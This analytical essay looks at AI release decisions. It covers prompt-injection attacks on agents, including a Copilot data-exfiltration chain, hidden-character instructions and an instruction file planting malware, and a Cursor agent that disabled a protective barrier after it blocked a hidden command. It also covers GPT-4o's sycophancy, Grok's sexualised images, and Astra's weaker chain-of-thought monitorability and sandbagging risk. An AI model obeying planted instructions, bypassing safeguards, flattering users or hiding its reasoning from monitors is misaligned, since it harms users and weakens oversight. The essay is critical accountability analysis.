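The number of successful attacks also depends on how much hostile text agents read. On 29 September OpenAI updated Astra's system card to describe "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day will probably encounter more attacks than one opened for a single task. If it encountered 18 times as many, the expected number of successful attacks would be about the same as before the improvement from 3.77% to 0.21%. On a debt card, this change in use should trigger a new decision even though the model is the same.

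### Normalization of deviance

Rehberger thinks the industry is getting used to a risk it should not accept. His December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, takes its title from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights that came back safely. NASA kept comparing new damage with what it had accepted last time instead of with its original standard, so it gradually tolerated more damage without anyone noticing that the standard had changed. Rehberger argues that AI companies similarly mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and then trust their agents with more.

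Willison, who shares this worry, asked whether anyone would care before prompt injection caused a headline-grabbing financial loss. There is now at least one report of a real attack. In October 2026 the firm Forever Security said it had found a file on a customer's computer that contained instructions for coding agents to install malware and steal login tokens. It stopped the attack before any meaningful damage, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Forever reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but said there was no bug for either company to patch, since agents are designed to follow instruction files of that type. One near miss, described by the firm that caught it, is weak evidence of how large the risk is. The small number of known losses could mean that the risk is small or that attackers have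 barely started.

Rehberger's 2024 report on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and documents, shows how an attacker could combine several weaknesses to steal private data. Hidden instructions in a message could make Copilot fetch other private messages without asking the user and place their contents invisibly in a link. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Microsoft had rated one of these weaknesses as low-severity by itself, which is understandable because invisible text in a link does little harm unless an attacker can put secrets there. Microsoft fixed the chain after Rehberger demonstrated it.

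The chain is an example of the problem with judging gaps one at a time. Invisible text came up again in Antigravity, where Rehberger found that Google's Gemini models followed instructions written in characters people couldn't see. He had first reported this weakness when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. It was mostly a curiosity in a chatbot, but in an agent that runs commands, it meant that a programmer could read a file carefully and still miss the attack.

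The developers' best reply is that they are measuring the problem and it is shrinking. Anthropic's browser agent has become harder to hijack, whereas NASA tolerated more damage over time. VentureBeat puts the hijacking rate without safeguards at 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and the rate then fell to 3.70% with Opus 5. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Rehberger's charge.

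Falling attack success rates are weaker evidence about the decisions to release, because companies gave agents more power and more users over the same period, so the total risk may have grown. In one announcement, Anthropic called a 1% rate a meaningful risk and widened access at a rate of 1.4%. That decision may have been right, but Anthropic did not name a rate at which it would have refused to widen access. If the company set a limit before testing, outsiders could see whether its standard was changing.

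### Limits, confirmations and warnings

Releasing an agent with the prompt injection gap isn't reckless in itself, since nobody can close the gap completely. A delay would still have had some benefit, because the attack rate without safeguards fell by nearly 90% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The decision to release should be judged by how far the developer limited what a hijacked agent could do while the defences improved.

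By that test, Anthropic's release of Claude for Chrome looks mostly prudent. Anthropic started with a preview, measured how often attacks succeeded, and widened access after that rate fell. Atlas is a harder case. OpenAI tested it extensively, made the agent ask before certain consequential actions, and offered a "logged-out mode" that keeps the agent from using the user's logged-in accounts. But users have to turn that mode on, and an agent that can't read email is less useful, so many people will presumably leave it off.

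Antigravity's launch looks closest to reckless. Google could have required approval for risky commands by default, even though it could not have eliminated prompt injection. Rehberger called the necessary changes "relatively simple bug fixes". The public record doesn't show whether the managers who approved the launch knew about the reports to Windsurf. If they did, the shortcut was deliberate. If they didn't, nobody had checked the code's history before releasing it, which was also careless.

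Asking users for approval doesn't always stop an attack. Forever Security also tested the browsers built into five coding assistants, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). In Cursor, a web page could get the agent to propose a hidden command, which the user approved with one keypress. When a protective barrier blocked the command, the agent turned the barrier off and tried again. The attack didn't work every time. Cursor patched the flaw three weeks after Forever reported it.

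Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports about a different flaw, in which one click on a local file could expose the rest of the disk. Both pointed to a prompt where programmers choose whether to trust a project folder. This is a reasonable defence in that a programmer may know where a project came from, which the software often can't determine. But Forever's Gal Weizman replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because an agent is unusable in an untrusted folder, so the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". Anthropic did accept a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. Microsoft's VS Code and OpenAI's Codex still had no fix on 29 October.

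OpenAI's tests of Astra in simulated workplaces suggest that confirmations prevent some kinds of harm better than others. When OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to ask for approval, unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks did not fall, with a rate of 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests relied on ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. Still, an agent can leak data during a step that looks routine, whereas a purchase is an obvious point at which to ask for approval.

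Leaked data often belongs to someone other than the user. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reads a malicious email and forwards sensitive tax documents to an attacker. If the user is an accountant, those documents may belong to clients. OpenAI advises users to check each confirmation carefully and avoid broad requests, such as telling an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. The clients don't see that advice and may not know that an agent reads their files.

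A warning helps those clients only if it changes what the accountant does. A developer that relies mainly on warnings may be treating its users fairly but being reckless towards the people whose data those users hold. Restricting the agent's access protects both groups. An agent working in logged-out mode can't open the accountant's mailbox and forward a tax return. OpenAI recommends that mode whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts, but it leaves the choice to the accountant.

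## GPT-4o: warnings before release

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. They had no figures to support this, whereas developers of browser agents could measure prompt injection before release. The figures OpenAI did have looked good, and it released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

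OpenAI knew about this gap only if a vague warning counts as knowledge. This matters more now that families have sued the company over the deaths of people who had used GPT-4o. According to Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026*, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of "knowingly releasing" a dangerously sycophantic chatbot.

### How users' approval shaped the model

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review of its own decision. The company trains an update partly by asking the model for responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to ChatGPT's memory.

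Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sculley and colleagues had warned about this kind of entanglement in machine learning ten years earlier.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, but an invented example shows how a small change in them can favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer pulls ahead once user ratings exceed a third of the total, so a team could raise their weight several times without trouble before one more small increase produced a model that flatters users.

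### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI checked the update in four main ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Did it cover sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline tests** of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Not broadly or deeply enough to catch it |
| **Safety tests**, mostly of misuse by malicious users | Good enough to pass | No |
| **A/B tests**, which compare versions on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update | Not directly |
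| **Hands-on testing** by internal experts | Some testers disliked the tone or thought the model felt off | Only through the testers' impressions |

OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for that investigation.

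Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the update, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. These results should have reassured OpenAI less than they did, because the company judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in such a test, so the good result was no evidence against the testers' worry.

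The two accounts differ on how specific that worry was. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but that nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, where some experts were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but never put it in a formal test report.

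OpenAI says it considered withholding the update because of the testers' subjective objections but launched it because the trial users liked it. It now calls that decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the experts' judgment.

In OpenAI's defence, a company can't stop a release every time a tester feels uneasy about it. How much weight the unease deserves depends on how often testers have been right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of those. If they also feel uneasy about half of the sound updates, an update that worries them has only a 15% chance of a serious flaw. If they feel uneasy about just one sound update in ten, the chance is 47%. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so it had a short track record to check, but it has not said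 how testers felt about the earlier updates.

Even a 15% chance of a real problem would probably have justified a short delay. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so users would have lost little by waiting a week while the testers worked out what was bothering them. The testers could have asked HH and the older model for opinions on 50 bad business plans and compared the answers.

### Five days in April

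OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

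OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem and two more to remove the update completely. That was quick for a product with 500 million weekly users, but too slow to make all the harm containable in Wallich and Douglas's sense, because someone in a crisis can act on bad advice the same evening. OpenAI described the flattery as a possible safety problem, because the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company noticed the problem through complaints and early usage data. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it had little chance of noticing a user who was getting worse and didn't complain.

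The rollback also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

This second decision is much easier to classify than the first. It was a deliberate shortcut, because Altman had publicly acknowledged the gap, an older version was available, and OpenAI kept GG in service for its other abilities. This may have been reasonable if GG was only mildly sycophantic, but OpenAI had not finished any test of how sycophantic it was.

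GPT-5, a less validating model, became the default in August 2025. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

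### New grounds for blocking a launch

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised better training and more evaluations. In a longer review three days later, it also changed its release rules. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases.

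OpenAI said it would now treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let some volunteers try updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. It had not formally announced the April update, and its release notes said too little about what had changed.

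These changes address the failure, since under the new rule the testers' unease could have stopped HH's release. But OpenAI did not say how strong an objection has to be or who may overrule it, and such a rule is hard to keep when the metrics and the testers disagree.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The April update had raised the number of people who came back each day.

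### The rushed tests of May 2024

GPT-4o's original launch had already caused an argument inside OpenAI. In July 2024 the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post report that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Testers compressed the work into one week to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described these events anonymously.

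OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team, who ran the tests, told the Post that the timing was "squeezed" but that one week was enough to complete them. His team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April, he had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

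The fallback plan weakens the complaint about the party, because OpenAI could have launched something safety-tested on the same date. But the plan would have helped only if a week was long enough to find the problems, and the advisers who reviewed the results also had little time. The preparedness team member said, "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

None of the Post's sources described a specific danger that OpenAI had found and ignored, and employees expected the model to pass the tests. The Post's report is therefore evidence that OpenAI accepted a less thorough safety check than some of its staff wanted, not that it released a model with a known defect. More time was unlikely to reveal the flattery that emerged later, because the tests were designed to detect catastrophic risks.

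### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

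OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that any harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That gap is separate from the one in the April update, which came too late to explain conversations that began in March.

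Most of the other plaintiffs also blame GPT-4o as a whole. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises a suit filed in November 2025, in which Zane Shamblin's family allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the 23-year-old's mental illness and suicide. Lawyers for several families argue that OpenAI released the product without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn people, and encouraged dependence through memory, human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy. If a court accepts this theory, the families won't need to show that a particular update caused the harm.

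On 3 February 2026 a judge joined 12 of these cases into one proceeding, in the Superior Court of California's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raine family opposed it. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On 4 August another judge approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In these procedural decisions, neither judge ruled on whether GPT-4o was defective or had caused anyone's death.

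Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

On 27 October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, filed a suit over her death in February 2026. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents say stopping the medication contributed to her death. Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice* notes that they have not proved this in court. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since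 discontinued. She reportedly died the day before OpenAI removed the model from the app.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many people GPT-4o harmed. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how many the chatbot made worse.

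### Did OpenAI know?

Three of the four questions about a release have fairly clear answers for the April update. OpenAI had a partial fix, because it could have kept the older, less sycophantic version while it investigated. It did little to limit exposure beyond monitoring for problems and being able to roll the update back, since the update went from a small trial to all users in about two days. Users bore most of the risk, and OpenAI didn't warn them. Third parties may also have borne some risk from ChatGPT's behaviour. In another lawsuit, lawyers allege that the chatbot encouraged a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025.

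What OpenAI knew is harder to determine. One reading is that it released the update without knowing about the problem. On this reading, the testers noticed an odd tone, but nobody understood what it meant. They had no measurement of it, the other results were good, and OpenAI withdrew the update once it saw what users were seeing.

One interpretation is that OpenAI deliberately accepted the risk of sycophancy, with enough information to understand the warning signs. It had already told its models not to be sycophantic and had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked staff to investigate. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone then objected to the new version, but OpenAI released it after considering the objection.

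The manager in the invented Amharic chatbot example knew the safety tests were missing, so her decision to launch was deliberate, even though she didn't know what the tests would have found. By the same standard, OpenAI's decision was deliberate if the people who approved the update knew that no test covered sycophancy and that testers were worried about it, even if they didn't know how bad the flattery would be.

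They may not have known both things. A team in a large company may discuss a problem on Slack without the person who approves the launch hearing about it. OpenAI has not published the testers' notes or said who made the final decision. The most useful evidence would be the Slack messages from before 25 April, the written results of the hands-on tests, and any minutes of the launch decision. The plaintiffs may obtain some of these through the courts, which will apply their own standards of fault.

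If those records show that testers gave the decision-makers examples of excessive flattery, the release was deliberate, and it looks reckless because a delay would have done little harm. If the testers reported only that the tone seemed odd, the release was inadvertent, but still hard to call prudent, because OpenAI had just started rewarding the model for pleasing users and had no test for whether it now pleased them too much.

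## Grok and sexualised images of people who never used it

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had it turn photographs of other people, mostly women and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Unlike GPT-4o's flattery, which mostly affected people who had chosen to talk to it, this harmed many people who had not chosen to use Grok and may not even have known it existed.

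Grok answers requests on X, Musk's social network, so it could make and publish an image in one step. SpaceX, another of his companies, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence that October.

### What xAI had in place

xAI allowed sexual content that its competitors mostly refused. It marketed Grok from the outset as a tool that would answer "spicy questions" other systems reject, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). In the summer of 2025 it launched an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, as Euronews (2026) reported. In December it opened image generation and editing to all users. By then it had run spicy mode for months, so it should have had a good idea of what people would ask for.

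Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November 2026, alleges that most major AI developers had designed their products not to make sexualised images and that xAI declined to do the same. He cites Grok's published system prompt, in which xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily imply that someone is underage. That is literally true, since some teenagers are 18 and people often call grown women girls. But a careful developer would have told Grok to err towards refusing such requests, because a wrongful refusal only leaves an adult without a picture, while wrongly agreeing may produce child sexual abuse material.

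The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X has produced three annual reports under this law, and none assessed Grok as a potential risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

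xAI's safety framework also showed signs of weakness. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, xAI did well on naming an owner for each key risk but badly on its protocol for go/no-go decisions. An owner who spots a problem can do little if the company has no clear procedure for stopping a release.

### How many images?

Three groups estimated how common the images were, and each measured something slightly different. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, published first. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), used 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images, and most of these people were women. In 2% of the images, the person appeared to be 18 or younger.

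The New York Times (2026) estimated that over nine days, at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. It called this estimate conservative.

The largest figure, about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The CCDH sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. The CCDH's estimate corresponds to applying that share to all 4.6 million images.

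In the same sample, CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. This figure is an estimate, although Vergnolle presents it as a minimum ("at least" 23,000). If the sample was random, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, so classification errors could make the estimate too high or too low.

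The three million figure is an estimate of images, not victims. CCDH did not look at the original photos or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may show invented people, or users who edited photos of themselves. However, all three estimates cover only images on X, so they miss images made in Grok's separate app and website.

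Despite these differences, all three groups put sexualised images at somewhere between two-fifths and two-thirds of what Grok was producing on X. Making such images was therefore one of the tool's main uses, which is the most important point for judging xAI.

### Restrictions and what they achieved

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain its actions. X's safety team had issued a statement that focused on child sexual abuse material, although nonconsensual sexualised images of adults are also illegal in many countries. On 7 and 8 January, Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The restrictions began on 9 January.

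| Date (2026) | Restriction | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| **9 January** | Only paying users can make images with Grok on X. | Paying users could still make sexualised images. |
| **14 January** | Grok on X stops editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. | Such images became much rarer on X, but Grok's own app and website still made more explicit ones. |
| **January** | Standalone Grok blocks images of real people in revealing attire, according to Ofcom. | Virginia alleges that users could still make non-consensual images there. |
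| **By October** | In the UK, standalone Grok blocks pornographic images, and its companion chatbots stop sexually explicit conversations. | Ofcom is monitoring whether the restrictions are applied. |

Restricting the tool to subscribers was a poor safeguard. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that verified users made 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the restriction would have cut the number of images by 78%. It may also have made offenders easier to trace, since they had to pay. But it did not protect a woman whose harasser had a subscription. It also gave X a reason to want more subscribers, and Virginia alleges in its complaint that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

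The block on editing seems to have worked better. AI Forensics found that on 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire was below 10%, down from around half. It measured this on or before the day X announced the block, so some of the fall probably came from the subscription rule or from changes X had not yet announced.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that people could make far more explicit images on Grok's own site and app than on X. Euronews reported that the group analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. That doesn't show how many depicted real people, but AI Forensics also found that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals.

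In February, Reuters reporters told Grok explicitly that the people in their photos had not consented, and it still produced sexualised images of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. An ambiguous request can't easily explain this. Investigators in the Virginia attorney general's office later reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to get around them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

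xAI says that it acted promptly to tighten its protections when it learned of the misuse, and that it tests and adjusts them "as abusers change tactics". It did make a large difference on X within about two weeks. It could have made a larger one by switching off the editing of photos of people altogether while it built a filter, which would have cost it some popularity for a few days.

### The investigations

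Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January to examine, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, as British law requires, and whether it took down illegal images quickly (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

By mid-October the case was still open, and Ofcom had not issued provisional findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content. It had set aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. That fault had little to do with the reports about Grok.

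Britain's Online Safety Act also generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person, unless the image is pornographic or the person can share it with the chatbot's other users. Ofcom said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in standalone Grok, where testers were finding the most explicit material. To its credit, xAI restricted that service anyway after talking to Ofcom. On 3 February, the UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI had processed people's data lawfully and built in appropriate safeguards.

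The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report on those risks before deploying the functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If such a report exists, it would be some of the best evidence of what the company knew. The case was still unresolved in early December. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the same law, but for earlier breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks.

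Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have not yet enforced the old ones.

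California's attorney general opened an investigation into X and xAI in January, The Media Leader reported, but no final result seems to be public. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that X misled the public in January about what its new restrictions would prevent, and wants the companies to give up any gains and pay $2,500 for each wilful violation. AsiaOne notes that both complaints draw heavily on news reports, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of everything in those reports.

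Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. France widened an existing investigation into X, and India ordered the company to review Grok's technology and governance and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

Some of the people in the images have gone to court themselves. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, alleges in a lawsuit that Grok users made sexualised images of her. The company rejects her claim and argues, according to IBTimes UK, that an AI image can't invade anyone's privacy if it is plainly made up. A court may have to decide whether that holds for an image of a real, recognisable person, which can humiliate that person even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

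### Misuse, a failed filter or a chosen policy?

xAI puts most of the blame on its users. It calls making such images a serious crime, and it has brought at least three federal lawsuits against people it accuses of doing so. Those users are certainly at fault, but that doesn't clear the developer. AI Forensics found that users did not need to circumvent anything, because Grok complied with simple, straightforward prompts. "Misuse" is a more convincing description when the behaviour is rare or takes some skill.

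xAI would have a better excuse if clever users had defeated a filter it had built and properly tested, because the gap would then have been inadvertent and perhaps prudent. Users did trade prompts for getting around Grok's limits, but this can't explain why plain requests worked so often in the first week. The fall on X to below 10% also shows that a partial fix existed and took days rather than years to install. By contrast, the developers of AI browsers still have no complete defence against prompt injection.

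xAI now says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have "no place" in Grok, and by that standard Grok clearly had a safety gap. xAI may still have chosen a permissive policy, in which case Grok did what the company wanted. Virginia takes roughly this view when it says that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". A developer can reasonably defend letting adults make erotic pictures of invented people, and Musk has called the criticism of Grok an excuse for censorship. But a company can allow such pictures without letting users undress strangers in photos, as X's block on editing photos of real people shows.

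From 5 January at the latest, "deliberate and reckless" fits better than any of these. A regulator had told the company what was happening, and turning the feature off was an obvious way to stop most of the harm. The company left it open to everyone for four more days and to subscribers for several days after that. If Grok made the images at a steady rate over the 11 days CCDH studied, about 8,500 of the 23,000 that appeared to show children date from 5 to 8 January.

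It is less certain that the December launch was deliberate. xAI had designed its image tool to produce adult content, so it must have known that people would ask for it. If Virginia quotes the system prompt fairly, somebody at xAI had also considered requests that mention teenagers and decided to be lenient. The launch was therefore probably deliberate, but confirming this would require test results from before the launch, or messages in which staff discussed photos of real people. If xAI ran no such tests, the launch may have been inadvertent, but it would still have been reckless, because it takes no special expertise to foresee that some people will use a tool that edits photographs and makes nudes to sexualise real people.

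### A fix that repays nothing

The comparison with debt works badly here. Once programmers rewrite bad code, it stops causing them extra work and the debt is cleared. xAI's block on editing real people's photos protected people whose photos nobody had used yet, but did nothing for those whose images were already circulating.

The images were difficult to remove. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reported that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in X posts on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that images also stayed online at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. Anyone who had saved a copy could post it again, and changes to later versions of Grok cannot prevent that.

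Several people used Grok to undress Daisy Dixon in images. She told the BBC she felt "humiliated", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*. Even if a court awarded someone like her money, people would still remember what they saw. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

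Grok's image editing tool would clearly have failed Wallich and Douglas's containment test before launch, because harm could begin within moments of Grok posting an image, while X announced its main restriction 16 days after the launch date CCDH gives. Their debt card lets a developer accept a gap temporarily, which makes sense if the developer can undo the damage or if harm is very unlikely in the meantime. Neither was true of a tool that let millions of people edit strangers' photos and publish the results. The developer should have entered "constrain" on the card and had the block on real people's photos in place before anyone had access.

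## GPT-6 Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra held back

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although its own tests showed that monitors were less likely to catch misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra than by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not keep closely enough to what its users had authorised.

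OpenAI had measured both problems before it made its release decisions, and it published its figures for Astra. There is therefore no dispute about whether it knew of them, whereas people still argue about whether it knew that GPT-4o flattered its users. The question here is why one known gap stopped a release and the other did not.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI uses other models as monitors, which read the chain of thought and the model's actions and flag anything that looks wrong. Monitorability is how reliably the monitors can detect unsafe behaviour.

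A model's reasoning matters most when its actions are ambiguous. A monitor can see an agent delete a company's files, but if a model does badly in a safety test, its answers don't show whether it was unable to do better or chose not to. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and it could make a model appear too weak to be dangerous.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much the chain of thought reveals. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning that omits the evidence a monitor needs, though most of the difference disappears when it writes more. Astra is also much better at following arbitrary rules about how it reasons, such as avoiding certain words. In OpenAI's tests with passages of around 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

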